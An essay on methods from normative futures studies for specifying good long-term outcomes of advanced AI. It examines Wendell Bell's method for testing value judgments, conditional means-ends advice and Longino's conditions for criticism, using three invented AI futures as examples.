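# Methods from normative futures studies for specifying good long-term AI outcomes

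## Preferable futures and the question advanced AI raises

Futures studies is a field of research on what may happen, what will probably happen and what people should want to happen. Inayatullah (2013), in *Futures Studies*, calls these possible, probable and preferable futures, and includes the worldviews and myths that underlie them in the subject. Researchers use the plural "futures" because they think that several are possible at any moment and that present choices help determine which one happens. Normative futures studies is the part of the field that describes, compares and justifies preferable futures. A preferable future is one that somebody judges better than the alternatives by values they can state.

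A possible future is anything that might happen, including things that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) gives the warp drive of Star Trek as an example. The paper also has a class of plausible futures, which current knowledge does not exclude. A probable future is one that is likely to happen, often because it continues a current trend. Voros treats these three classes as matters of information, but preferable futures as a matter of what people want. Since people's values differ, so do the futures they prefer.

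A preferable future can therefore be probable or barely possible. Voros's example is the Moon landing. When President Kennedy made it his preferred future in 1961, nobody had the knowledge to carry it out. Partly because of his preference, people developed that knowledge over the decade, and the landing went from merely possible to plausible, then to probable, and happened in 1969.

*Evolution of futures studies* (Kuosa, 2011), a survey of rival ways to divide up the field, credits the categories of possible, probable and preferred futures to Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, an American research organisation. In 1981, Amara also proposed three premises for the field. In Voros's adaptation, these are that the future is open, that nobody can predict it, and that present choices influence it. The last premise brings in values, because people need grounds for choosing.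 Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting*, hold that futures forecasting differs from scientific prediction in purpose, not in rigour. A scientist wants to test a model, while a futures researcher wants a model good enough for people to make decisions with.

Wendell Bell, the American sociologist who wrote *Foundations of Futures Studies*, defined the field's purposes more broadly. *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research* (Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller, 2015) quotes him as saying that they are to "discover or invent, examine or evaluate, and propose" futures of all three kinds. Proposing is the demanding part, because a researcher who proposes a preferable future must explain why it is preferable.

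### Exploratory and normative work

Exploratory work starts from the present and examines what could follow from it, while normative work starts from an aim. The distinction was already in use in the 1960s, when Erich Jantsch applied it to technological forecasting. According to *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), Jantsch argued that planners should use normative forecasting to set goals for technology, as in the Apollo programme. The paper also gives a later version of the distinction, in which predictive studies address what will happen, explorative studies address what can happen, and normative studies address how to reach a certain target.

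That last question takes the target as given. In this literature, a study can be called "normative" because it works towards a goal, regardless of who chose it or why, or because it tries to show that the goal is worth having. The two meanings are easy to confuse. The Apollo program needed a great deal of the first kind of work but, once Kennedy had decided on the goal, rather little of the second. With advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, there is no agreed goal to start from, so the second kind is also needed.

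Much of the early work had little to do with either. In 1964 Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon, researchers at RAND, an American institute with roots in military research, presented what they regarded as a general theory of prediction. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) describes their Delphi method. Researchers asked a group of experts how probable various developments were and when to expect them. They then repeated the questionnaire, asking the experts to revise their answers in light of the majority view, and treated convergence as accuracy. A quarter of the experts described a nuclear war as highly probable.

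Kuusi and colleagues note that experts have since used Delphi surveys to rate how preferable a future is as well as how probable. The procedure adapts easily to questions of preferability, but it is less clear that experts have the same authority on them. An engineer, for example, may know better than most people when a technology will arrive without knowing better whether anyone should want it.

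Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political thinker, was one of two Europeans who pushed the field towards values. In the early 1960s he ran a project called Futuribles, a play on the French for "possible futures". In *Futuribles* (de Jouvenel, 1965), he maintained that there cannot be a science of the future, though there are rigorous ways of thinking about it. Andersson writes that he always saw the future as a choice between several developments.

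Robert Jungk, a journalist who directed the organisation Mankind 2000, complained more bluntly in *The Need for Social Invention* (Jungk, 1967) that many groups were studying the probable and the possible future, but very few were studying the desirable one. He also objected that governments, military establishments and large firms had produced almost all the serious research on the future, because it cost so much. Jungk wanted trade unions, universities and parliaments to have their own "look-out groups", which any group in society could consult.

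Hallock Hoffman, who took part in the same discussion, doubted that extra planning groups would make the gathering and analysis of information more democratic. Jungk agreed that even with several civilian RANDs, an intellectual elite might still impose its image of the future on everyone else. He said that asking the public directly did not work well either, because most people produced clichés after going so long without being asked. But he had seen patient questioning revive their imagination.

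Participation did become common later, at least in Europe. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, reports that participatory approaches gained influence over two decades, especially in the European Union's foresight activities, which brought in stakeholders and researchers from several disciplines. Participation changes whose values enter the work, but it does not settle whether those values are good.

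### Why nobody can check a preference as they check a forecast

Robert Hutchins also raised the philosophical difficulty in the 1967 discussion, when he asked Jungk whether the desirable future could be investigated scientifically in the same way as the probable and possible ones. Jungk conceded that it could not, but added that pursuing a desirable future without scientific tools is like trusting only the naked eye in an age of telescopes. The chemist Linus Pauling went further and thought that scientific methods could help answer which future is desirable.

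Jungk's comparison is a good argument for learning the facts before choosing an aim, but it does not show that facts alone can determine the aim. A statement about how things are does not by itself imply a statement about how they should be. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", and usually trace it to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Even if everyone agreed that AI would do most paid work by 2040, they could still disagree about whether to welcome it. Judging the change good or bad requires a value premise, such as that people are better off when they do not have to earn a living. More data on wages or leisure would not remove the need for such a premise.

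Kuusi and colleagues point out that nobody can directly check whether a forecast is true before its date, so knowledge about possible futures can only be well-argued belief. They do not count a study as futures research if it collects facts that favour one future and ignores similar facts that point elsewhere. So in the present, forecasts and preferences look rather alike, because people offer reasons for both and others judge whether those reasons are good.

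When the date of a forecast arrives, people can check whether it was correct, but they can't check a preference about the future in the same way. If someone forecasts that AI will do half of all paid work by 2040, anyone can measure the share in 2040. If someone says instead that this would be a good thing, people may still disagree even if it happens exactly as described. If it never happens, that does not show that it would have been bad. People living in such a future would learn something relevant, for example that those without jobs were lonelier than expected, but this counts against the preference only for someone who already thinks that loneliness matters.

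Virmajoki (2026), in *The shining*, observes that futures researchers often ask about probability and desirability at the same time, although probability is a relatively objective concept and desirability a relatively subjective one. One response is to treat preferences as tastes, which researchers can record but not assess. Voros's primer comes close to this when it calls preferable futures largely emotional. Kuosa describes a more ambitious position, in which futures researchers take a stance among the alternatives and hold that people can discuss and study even values rationally. Bell defended a version of this position, arguing that "ought" claims rest on testable factual reasons.

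A more modest position does not require anyone to prove a value. Virmajoki suggests that theories from political philosophy can make the normative claims in a futures study clearer and open them to debate. For example, John Rawls held that inequalities should help those who are worst off, while Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just, however unequal, if the transactions that led to it were fair. Knowing both theories helps a researcher notice which one a scenario assumes, even though it does not settle the dispute between them.

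### Criteria, descriptions and targets

"Specifying a good outcome" can mean at least three activities, and people who disagree about whether someone has done it often mean different ones.

Specifying a good outcome can mean naming value criteria, the features by which people judge futures better or worse, such as safety or self-government. People can use a list of criteria to compare futures, but the list does not describe what a good future looks like or specify how much safety to give up for a little more self-government.

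It can also mean describing a future. When the authors of a description want to bring that future about, it is a vision. Kuusi and colleagues treat an organisation's vision as the shared dream future of its members, and warn the members to be prepared for a high probability that it will not come true. They mention the common assumption that people work harder for a vision the more they desire it, and add that the empirical evidence is missing. Beside visions they place "acceptable futures", which score high enough on a simple product:

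expected value = expected desirability × expected accessibility

Accessibility replaces probability here because people have to act to reach the future in question. Suppose a group gives its dream future a desirability of 10 and an accessibility of 0.1, and a duller future 6 and 0.5. Multiplying each pair gives the dream future a score of 1 and the duller future a score of 3. This is a sensible correction to wishful thinking, but it leaves all the difficulty about values in the desirability scores, which the group has to choose beforehand.

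Setting a target is a third activity. A target states an aim specifically enough to rule out some present choices and to show later whether people met it. For example, Damsø and colleagues' plan for the Danish region of Zealand aims for the region to produce all its own energy from renewable sources in 2050. They projected that unchecked demand would grow from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, but they could quantify only 129 petajoules of renewable resources. The plan therefore depends on savings that could reduce demand to 75 petajoules. It also rules out importing biomass, because producing it elsewhere could change land use there. A vision of "a green Zealand" would have allowed almost all the options they rejected.

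Precision is not enough, of course. A target can be exact and still aim at something nobody should want.

### Three demands on a method

Advanced AI makes this question urgent because it could quickly change who works, who owns what and who makes decisions, and some of these changes may be hard to undo. In late 2026, companies and legislatures are already making choices that affect these changes, but the philosopher William MacAskill thinks there is still no positive vision of where those choices should lead.

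To help with those choices, a method has to meet three demands:

- It must give reasons that others can test.
- It must let others contest the values.
- It must yield a target that guides present choices.

Someone might hold that people should keep making important decisions because those who stop lose the ability to decide well. This reason is testable, since psychologists can study whether people do lose that ability. There would be nothing to investigate if they said only that handing decisions to machines is undignified, without explaining what dignity is or how losing it would affect anyone.

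Values are contestable when their holders set out both the values and the reasons behind them so that others can find, challenge and change them. This matters in practice because, as Hausstein (2020) explains in *The Enduring Quest for the Future and Its Consequences for Scientific Inquiry*, moral visions of the future compete in the present, and whoever defines the valid one gains an advantage over everyone else. Some people have an interest in closing the discussion early, and a vision whose values are hard to find serves that interest, even if its creators meant no harm.

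Good discussions are likely to fail when they have to produce a target. A group can examine its evidence, air every disagreement and then conclude that AI should benefit everyone, a statement that would not require any company or ministry to do anything differently. Specificity and open discussion are probably in tension, because a more specific target gives people more to object to, and people who argue openly tend to soften the wording until everyone can agree to it.

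### Three invented futures

Methods are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The following futures are invented for that purpose. They are not forecasts, and many others are possible.

- In future A, AI does nearly all paid work, and everyone receives an equal share of the income.
- In future B, AI consists of capable, controllable tools, and people keep the decisions.
- In future C, many local AI systems answer to separate owners and communities.

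The description of A leaves out who governs, B's leaves out how people divide the income, and C's leaves out whether the communities are rich or poor, or on good terms with one another. Two people who disagree about A and B may have made different assumptions about these missing details. Someone who imagines A with a healthy democracy and B with mass poverty is not really comparing equal shares against human control.

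Some of the disagreement is factual. Whether AI can do nearly all paid work is a question for forecasters, and whether capable tools stay controllable is partly a question for engineers. Evidence could also help show whether separate ownership in C is more likely to prevent anyone from gaining too much power or to leave weak communities with weak systems. But Rawls and Nozick would still disagree about A even if they agreed on all the facts. An equal division of income contains no inequality that Rawls's principle would rule out, whereas Nozick would ask whether the state had taken the income from people who had acquired it fairly.

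None of the three is a target yet. A country that favoured A might commit to paying every resident an equal share of a stated fraction of AI revenue by 2035, which would rule out signing away its claim on that revenue now. A country that favoured B might require that by 2030 a named official can reverse any AI system's decision about a person's benefits or liberty. Its agencies would then have to stop buying systems that make such reversals impossible.

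## Wendell Bell's method for testing value judgments

A country that set either of those targets would still have to explain why it preferred future A or future B. Bell thought futures researchers could help. He held that "ought" claims rest on factual reasons, and if they do, people can judge preferable futures objectively. Bell (2004) devotes a chapter of *Foundations of Futures Studies Volume 2* to how to do this.

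Bell's view that value judgments can be objective was a minority one. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, notes that many people have come to treat it as common sense that value judgments are subjective. According to a profile by Stevenson (2024), Bell admitted that his belief was unorthodox but expected scholars to accept it faster than the Catholic Church accepted Galileo. He said that he had seen the method work and that others could learn it. His testimony is some evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence that values are objective, since a procedure can help people settle disputes even if there is no truth for it to find.

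In *Values, Education and the Future*, a 1992 paper that Fatma Gargouri later translated into Arabic, Bell (2025) complains that futurists share visions of a better world but have not convincingly justified the values behind them. He warns that without a justification, a vision may look like a mixture of good intentions, unexamined commitments and gut feeling. He offers three models for justifying values.

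### Commitments and means

In the commitment model, people start from a value they sincerely hold and work out what consistency with it requires. Bell's example is freedom of expression. People who share that value can use logic and evidence to argue about whether it covers shouting in a crowded place, criticising the government, or marching peacefully against an employer. Similarly, a country committed to human control over AI could ask whether that commitment allows its welfare office to let software refuse a claim that no official has read.

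The means-ends model starts from a goal. For example, if you do not want to die of lung cancer, you should stop smoking. Given that goal, the "should" depends on whether stopping lowers the risk, which doctors can study. Bell thinks ordinary people turn many of their moral choices into factual questions in this way. The Zealand energy plan has the same form, because its planners took renewable self-sufficiency as given and calculated what it would require.

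Bell argues that both models are insufficient by comparing Adolf Hitler with Martin Luther King. Hitler was committed to conquest and to exterminating six million people, while King was committed to equal access to public services and to securing the rights of millions of Americans. Each could act consistently with his commitment and choose effective means of achieving it. Neither model provides a basis for judging King's commitment better, so the choice of commitment remains arbitrary.

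An example that Bell used for another purpose shows the same weakness. Stevenson recounts that one of Bell's students wrote a critique of American management methods in the Vietnam War, including the cost-benefit analysis and production quotas that Robert McNamara had brought from the Ford Motor Company. Bell blamed the managers for trusting false data, such as inflated body counts. But the managers could not have learned from accurate body counts whether the war was worth fighting.

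### Five tests for a reason

Bell's third model draws on the philosopher Keekok Lee, who questions the assumption that strict implication is the only legitimate link between statements in *A New Basis for Moral Philosophy* (1985). One statement strictly implies another if the second cannot be false when the first is true. By that standard, no fact about the world implies an "ought", but the standard also excludes most of what people reasonably believe. A wet street is good evidence of rain, although somebody may have hosed it down. Lee proposes a looser relation called epistemic implication, which Bell uses to show how facts can support an "ought" as evidence without proving it. Futures researchers already accept something similar for forecasts. For example, *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* argues that the case for a prediction rests on evidence rather than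 proof.

As Bell presents the theory, every moral assertion has a prescriptive part and a descriptive part that people can test. The "ought" stands if the descriptive part passes the test and fails if it does not, though later evidence may still correct an "ought" that stands. Reports of the speaker's own state of mind, such as "because it disgusts me", do not count as reasons.

Lee sets five tests for a reason. Bell's paper names them without defining them, so the explanations below partly rely on how he uses them:

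- **Seriousness:** the reason is a definite claim, offered in earnest, that somebody could investigate.
- **Referential relevance:** the reason concerns the same people or things as the judgment.
- **Causal relevance:** the fact makes a difference to whatever the judgment is about.
- **Causal independence:** the fact does not result from people already holding the judgment or acting on it.
- **Empirical truth:** the fact is true.

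"You should stop smoking because smoking causes lung cancer" meets all five criteria. With "because the packets are ugly" as the reason, the argument fails on causal relevance, at least if the subject is the smoker's health.

### Should women obey men?

Bell's example is a chauvinist who claims that women should obey men because women are less intelligent. Bell counts this reason as serious because researchers can check it by comparing men's and women's scores on intelligence tests. It is referentially relevant because it is about women. The Arabic text contradicts itself on causal relevance. The reason fails this test there, but the explanation given is that the less intelligent obviously have to obey, which would make it pass. Bell rejects the reason anyway because it fails the test of empirical truth. Women are not less intelligent than men, so the chauvinist has to revise his claim.

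He does not apply causal independence here, but an example shows how it would work. Suppose a society keeps girls out of school because it expects wives to obey, and women then score lower on tests. The difference in scores would be real, but it could not justify the expectation of obedience, because that expectation would have produced it.

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Women are less intelligent than men.
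2. Less intelligent people should obey more intelligent people.
3. So women should obey men.

Premise 1 is false. Even if it were true on average, it would not be enough, because many women would still score higher than many men, and by premise 2 those men should obey those women. The chauvinist's conclusion follows only if every woman is less intelligent than every man.

The chauvinist never mentions premise 2, which is a value judgment. *What can we know about the future?* (2021) recommends that futures researchers set out their claims using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a general rule called a warrant justifies moving from the facts to the claim. Premise 2 is the chauvinist's warrant, and once he has written it down, others can challenge it.

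Lee's tests can check the facts offered in defense of the warrant, but each defense also relies on a further value that the tests leave unsettled. If asked why the less intelligent should obey, the chauvinist might answer that intelligent people make better decisions for everyone. That is another factual claim, and probably a poor one, since intelligent rulers have often made decisions mainly for themselves. But it supports obedience only if people should obey whoever makes the best decisions for them, which is another value judgment.

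Lee could reply that the demand for a complete list of premises assumes that a good argument must be a strict implication, which she denies. Scientists also rely on background assumptions that they do not list. This is a fair answer to someone who wants proof, but her argument still depends on a value, because the same fact can support opposite conclusions when combined with different values. For someone who thinks that less intelligent people need more power over their own lives because others can easily exploit them, premise 1 would be a reason against obedience.

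Philosophers still disagree about whether people can investigate morality the way they investigate nature. In *Controversies on Cornell Realism*, Hung rejects some of the arguments against this idea but still distinguishes normative ethics from empirical science.

### What a failed test shows, and what a passed one does

Bell's paper concludes that, on the evidence, women should not obey men. Most readers will agree with that conclusion, but it does not follow from the test. The test shows only that one reason for obedience fails, and a chauvinist may have others, such as tradition or scripture.

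Bell links the method to Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. The two procedures have different logical forms:

- Popper: if theory T is true, we will observe O. We do not observe O. So T is false.
- Bell: R is a reason for judgment J. R is false. So J is false.

Only the first argument is valid, because the theory implies the observation but the judgment does not imply the reason given for it. Suppose villagers say that nobody should drink from a well because a witch cursed it. Their reason is false, but their judgment could still be right, since the well may contain arsenic.

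One fix would be to ask people in advance which findings would make them give up a judgment. If the chauvinist agreed that women should obey only if they are less intelligent, then showing that they are not would refute his judgment, at least for him. Few chauvinists would agree to this, and few of their opponents would either. If a study reported that women scored lower on intelligence tests on average, defenders of equality would answer, with good reason, that equal standing never depended on test scores. They would be refusing a test they want the chauvinist to accept, so the method works best when both sides list all their reasons at the start.

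Even the factual part can be hard to settle. Virmajoki mentions the well-known thesis in the philosophy of science that hypotheses depend on background assumptions, which affect how people interpret a failed test. The chauvinist could dismiss contrary results by saying that intelligence tests measure the wrong thing.

Still, people often do hold value judgments for factual reasons, and refuting those reasons can matter a great deal. Bell had done this kind of work well before he read Lee. In the 1950s, many American intellectuals looked down on the suburbs and wrote of "split-level headaches" and the "eclipse of community". Stevenson reports that Bell's urban research found that people liked the suburbs and had gotten much of what they moved there for. This refuted the objection that suburban residents were miserable, but it didn't address the objection that suburbs used too much land.

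In *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, Bell writes that falsifiable claims which survive serious attempts to refute them "may be provisionally accepted as true". That is sensible for factual claims offered as reasons for a proposal, but a proposal can still be bad when the reason for it is true and relevant.

Lee's tests do not cover how much weight a reason deserves against other reasons, as one of Bell's own proposals illustrates. At a conference in 1978, Bell showed that young men of colour were over-represented throughout the American criminal justice system by more than chance could explain. He then suggested that judges keep a list of the groups under-represented in prison and imprison guilty defendants from those groups to help fill the quota. Bell may have wanted to provoke his audience, but taken at face value, his reason is serious, true and about the right people,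 and a quota would reduce the imbalance. Many people could accept all of that and still object to sending someone to prison partly because too few people like him are there. Lee's tests also do not stop anyone from testing only the reasons on one side, so Kuusi and colleagues' rule against one-sided collections of facts is also needed.

### Reasons about futures nobody has seen

A reason for preferring one distant future to another is usually a claim about what would happen in it, which nobody can observe yet. Bell did not think this was a special problem. Peter Bishop, reviewing Bell's first volume for Actuarial Futures (1998), quotes him as seeing "little philosophical difference" between justifying beliefs about the past or present and justifying beliefs about the future. Under Bell's critical realism, people can know the real world but never with certainty, and a belief need only be reasonable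 to be justified, even if it later proves false.

Virmajoki supports part of this by pointing out that historians, astrophysicists and evolutionary biologists also use indirect evidence to study things they cannot observe directly. But future events, unlike past ones, have left no traces such as letters or fossils, so evidence about them has to come from causes that people can study now and from cases that resemble the future in question.

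How well historical evidence can test a value judgment about the future depends on how closely past cases resemble that future. Suppose somebody prefers future C, with its many local AI systems, because divided ownership keeps anyone from dominating everyone else. Historians can check whether divided ownership of land or newspapers has had that effect. Evidence that it has not would count against the general claim. If it has, the claim has survived a test, but not the one it is most likely to fail, because land cannot copy itself or help its owner seize more land, as an AI system might. Popper's approach gives a claim credit for surviving tests that could easily have refuted it, and those tests may not yet be possible for a future without close precedents.

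Bell also liked the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a society that treats every planned change as an experiment and uses the results to plan the next one. This would help much more with changes that a single town can try and reverse than with a change that happens everywhere at once. Bell thought that futurists have a special obligation not to encourage futile or harmful actions, and it seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence for actions that nobody can undo.

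### Values that biology and social life make common

Bell has a further argument against treating values as arbitrary. In his 1992 paper, he traces many of them to human biology. People everywhere feel hunger, thirst, pain, fear and joy, and live under the same physical laws, so they have similar basic needs and come to value what satisfies them. Other values come from living in groups. People can learn from one another only if they are mostly honest and trust each other, so every society comes to value honesty and trust. Bell adds hard work, sharing, loyalty and respect for authority to these shared values. He thinks cultures often differ only in how they express a value. For instance, people may show respect by bowing, kneeling or standing up.

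Bell pays particular attention to cooperation. He draws on Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who studied games in which the same players meet repeatedly and each is tempted to cheat. Bell's advice from this work includes not envying the other player's success, not cheating first, and answering in kind. Axelrod's work helps explain why cooperative values spread among people who expect to meet again. Bell also wanted people to care for future generations, but the work explains much less about why they should, because future generations cannot return the favour.

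Agreement alone would be a weak argument that a value is objectively correct. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a blog post arguing against the philosopher Michael Huemer, compares moral convergence to the spread of neckties. People in many civilisations now wear ties, but nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct choice. This objection applies less to Bell than to Huemer, because Bell explains the agreement by people's real needs.

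His explanation is open to a different objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*: if morals are products of evolution, they are about survival and reproduction, not moral truth. Bell could answer that he needs no moral truth beyond what helps people survive and live well. But that would make the universal values means to a given end, which is the model he found insufficient. This may not matter much in practice, since nearly everyone accepts that end.

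More importantly, common values can do harm. Bell knew that traditions do not always help the people who live by them, and gives the example of female genital cutting. He cites a 1990 estimate that 90 to 100 million women then living in Africa had undergone it, and condemns the practice because it violates justice, care and the rights of children. But his list also includes loyalty and respect for authority, which probably help keep the practice going. So the list does not show which values should take priority when they conflict. Bell also held that people should question all values, "including yours and mine", and devoted a chapter to the question of which human values ought to change. If a universal value may need to change, universality cannot be the final test of whether a value is good.

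The values are also very general. For example, supporters of all three invented futures could appeal to freedom, which is on the longer list that Stevenson reports. People are free from having to earn a living in future A, free to make their own decisions in B, and free from any single owner of the technology in C. Bell seems to have seen this problem, because he calls the origins of values an important step towards justifying them, but too general to replace a specific procedure such as Lee's.

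### Do people without work lose purpose?

Take the claim that countries should avoid future A, with its equal incomes and almost no paid work for people, because people without work lose purpose. The full argument is something like this:

1. In future A, most people have no paid work.
2. People without paid work lose purpose.
3. Losing purpose is bad for people.
4. This harm outweighs the benefits of future A, and there is no easier way to prevent it.
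5. So countries should avoid future A.

Premise 1 is part of the description of A. Premise 2 is the reason that Lee's tests apply to most directly.

Whether it is serious depends on what "purpose" means. If losing purpose means no longer feeling that one's life has a direction, psychologists can ask people about it before and after they stop working. If purpose means being needed by others, someone could lack it and still be content, so a survey about feelings would miss the loss. The person making the claim has to choose a meaning before anybody looks for evidence.

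Referential relevance is harder to satisfy than it looks. The obvious evidence comes from unemployed people today, but most of them have lost income, and they live among people who have jobs. Neither would be true of most people in future A. Other groups without paid work may be more like the people in future A, at least in some respects. For example, many Haredi (ultra-Orthodox Jewish) men in Israel study religious texts instead of taking jobs. Lior Gazit's article *Beyond Income*, which the Journal of Futures Studies posted in November 2026, considers Haredi society in connection with life after work.

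| Group without paid work | Secure income? | Do others accept that they do not work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who have lost their jobs | Usually not | Often not |
| Retired people with good pensions | Yes | Yes |
| People living on an inheritance | Yes | It varies |
| Haredi men who study full time | Often not | Yes, in their community |

Comparing these groups would also help assess causal relevance. If only people who have lost their jobs report less purpose, the cause is probably poverty or shame, and future A might avoid both. If all four groups report less, the lack of work is a more likely cause. The comparison would be rough, because retired people are older and heirs may differ from other people in many ways. A better study would follow workers whose employer closes, including some who keep their full pay for several years, and compare them with similar workers who keep their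 jobs.

The claim is weak on causal independence. People without jobs may feel useless because everyone around them believes that a worthwhile life requires a job. Someone who wants to avoid future A because it lacks work may share this belief, and if so, their judgment helps cause the loss that is supposed to justify it. Researchers could check whether the loss is smaller in communities that respect people for things other than work, but they could not easily find out how long the belief would last once hardly anyone had a job.

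The next test is whether the premises are empirically true. "People without work lose purpose" is almost certainly true of some people and false of others, so studies would need to measure how many people it is true of. They might find, for example, that one person in five suffers a lasting loss of purpose despite a secure income. Researchers could also find out how many people feel that their present jobs have no purpose, and whether caring for relatives, voluntary work or study makes up for a lost job. Future A abolishes only paid work, so these activities would still be available. If they worked well, the second half of premise 4 would be false, and a government might do better to expand them before the jobs disappear than to try to avoid future A.

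The rest of premise 4 requires weighing harms against benefits. The studies could show that one person in five loses purpose and that three in five are glad to have left their jobs, but they could not determine how far the second group's relief makes up for the first group's loss.

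## Other accounts of objectivity in judging futures

Bell wanted researchers to show that some ends are better than others. Many philosophers think this asks too much of research, but they do not treat judgments about preferable futures as mere taste. Some want researchers to give only conditional advice and leave the choice of ends to other people. Others rely on open criticism within a community, or on exposing the assumptions behind a picture of the future.

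### Advice that depends on an end

Bell found the means-ends model insufficient because it could not show that King's goal was better than Hitler's. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto (2024), in *Assessing Value-Laden Technology*, accepts that limit but still builds on the model. He uses the philosopher G. H. von Wright's idea of a technical norm, which states that anyone who wants A and believes the situation is B ought to do X. Researchers can investigate whether X brings about A in situation B, and the answer doesn't depend on how they feel about A.

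In 1960 the governor of Mauritius asked Richard Titmuss, a British professor of social administration, how to control the island's population. Titmuss recommended social security to reduce parents' need for large families. Someone who thought the island had too few people could still check whether it would have that effect.

Niiniluoto calls research of this kind "value-intensive" but value-neutral, because it serves ends such as health or peace without having to prove that they are good. In an earlier chapter, he describes futures studies as visionary plans for a better world combined with a science of how to carry them out, and contrasts this with Bell's approach. Virmajoki objects that futures researchers often want only to understand how people think about the future, not to change it. This objection holds for the field as a whole, but less for its normative part.

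Technical norms are also a good defence against claims that technology leaves people no choice. Niiniluoto argues that such claims always depend on a value premise, usually an unstated one. For example, "schools have to adopt AI tutors", which sounds like a fact about technology, might in full be "if you want higher test scores without hiring more teachers, adopt AI tutors". Once the premise is stated, parents who care more about something else can reject the claim.

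Gerhard Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, works out the logic of this kind of advice. In its simplest form, the inference is:

1. End E is impossible without means M.
2. So if E is valuable overall, M is valuable overall.

The inference also holds if M is the best available means to E, but not if M is merely sufficient. Breaking through a wall lets fresh air into a room, but so does opening a window. "Overall" matters too, because an end can be attractive in itself and still not be worth what it takes to achieve it. Schurz therefore wants researchers to list the side effects of any means they recommend. This adds nothing to the logic, since anyone who values E overall has already accepted the side effects of achieving it, but in practice people often agree to an end before they have thought about them.

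Schurz's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view. Science could not establish that a lockdown was necessary, because that depended on how much freedom people would give up for a given gain in health. A year later the academy presented two options, a lockdown for everyone or restrictions only for the unvaccinated. Schurz considers this a great improvement, because people who disagreed with the academy's preference could now say so without denying the science.

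He treats uncertainty in the same way. Suppose the probability of an earthquake is *p*, being at home during one would cost a person *H*, and leaving home for a few days would cost *L*. The expected cost of staying is *p* × *H*, so leaving is better if

*p* × *H* > *L*

Schurz thinks experts should state the risk, explain what it means for people with different priorities, and let them decide. If *p*, the probability of an earthquake, is 5 percent, people should leave when they think being caught at home would be more than 20 times as bad as leaving. A mother with small children may leave while a farmer with livestock stays. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed more than 300 people, the Italian public instead heard an "all-clear". A court convicted six earthquake experts over it, though judges later acquitted them.

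A parliament could receive similar advice about AI. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country which hands certain decisions to AI systems now will never be able to take them back, and that waiting a year would remove this risk. Waiting then makes sense for anyone who thinks the permanent loss would be more than 20 times as bad as a year's delay. The mother and the farmer in L'Aquila could each act on their own priorities, but a country has to make one choice for everyone, and the parliament can't tell from the advice whose priorities should determine it.

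### Does this leave the choice of ends untouched?

One objection is that conditional advice helps least with the hardest question about advanced AI, which is what future to aim for. Researchers could tell a government how to reach any of the three invented futures, and the government would still not know which to choose.

Conditional advice does better than this suggests, because many apparent ends are means. Schurz calls a value fundamental if it does not derive from another value by means-ends reasoning. "People should keep paid jobs" is probably fundamental for very few people. Most want jobs to exist because jobs provide income or purpose, or because governments listen to workers who can go on strike. Each reason is a claim about causes and effects, which researchers can study.

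The inference also works backwards, so good information about means can rule out an end. If E is impossible without M, and M is unacceptable, then E is unacceptable too. For example, future A gives everyone an equal share of the income from AI, which may require an authority strong enough to collect nearly all of it. If voters could not remove an authority that strong, people who care about being able to remove their rulers have a reason to reject future A, or at least to look for a version without that authority.

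It cannot rank the ends that remain, and Schurz thinks no science can, because the highest principles of ethical theories are either almost empty or highly controversial. In a divided society, he suggests, experts should work out the best option for each of several political positions. For AI, this would produce something like a list of the best options and their trade-offs, which most governments do not have now.

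Someone also has to choose which precise aims to study. An aim as vague as "AI should benefit everyone" could become "everyone gets an equal income" or "nobody is worse off than today", and those call for different policies. Schurz accepts that interests influence which questions researchers ask, but he argues that once a question is precise, the best method for answering it no longer depends on those interests, and that the answer may show that the question was badly chosen. His example is a drug company that pays for a study of which antidepressants work best. If therapy works better for some kinds of depression, a rigorous study will at least find that the drugs have limited success there. This reply works less well for ends, because a study could find how to equalise incomes without revealing that people would have preferred shorter working hours.

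Niiniluoto wants people to discuss ends publicly and freely in a democratic community, so that the quality of the ends would depend on the quality of the discussion. He rejects the idea that an elite should settle everyone's values, and also the idea that value choices are arbitrary and only political power can settle them.

### Longino's conditions for good criticism

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, developed an account of what makes discussion good, though she was writing about scientific knowledge. She argues that some of the background assumptions behind a hypothesis contain values. People seldom notice their own assumptions, because they seem obvious. For example, an economist may record a fall in working hours as a loss because less output seems obviously worse. A colleague who has cut her hours to look after her father is more likely to question that assumption.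 Values can also affect the words people use to describe data, such as whether they call the same workers "freed" or "displaced".

On this view, a method is objective to the degree that it allows criticism which can change what a community believes. Longino rejects the assumption that a practice cannot be rational if it is social. In Shala (2015), in *A new path in foresight validation?*, her four conditions are:

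- **Recognised places for criticism**, such as journals and conferences, where criticism counts for nearly as much as original research.
- **Shared standards** that critics can appeal to, such as agreement with the evidence or relevance to social needs.
- **Response from the community**, whose beliefs must change over time as a result of the criticism.
- **Equal intellectual authority**, so that no set of assumptions dominates because its supporters have political power.

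A summary in Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* limits this equality to qualified people. This limit is reasonable in chemistry, but it is much harder to say who is qualified to judge whether a future without jobs would be good.

Shala uses the conditions to examine the quality criteria for futures research that Kuusi and colleagues proposed. Their criteria apply to a "futures map", which contains all the relevant pictures of the future that a project has identified, how they relate to one another and to the present, and when each might happen and how desirable it is. If two maps are otherwise equally good, the better one:

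1. covers more possible futures that might matter to its users;
2. is better at identifying the futures that matter most;
3. takes account of more facts about causes;
4. explains those facts with fewer scenarios;
5. makes sense to more users;
6. gives the key users a better understanding.

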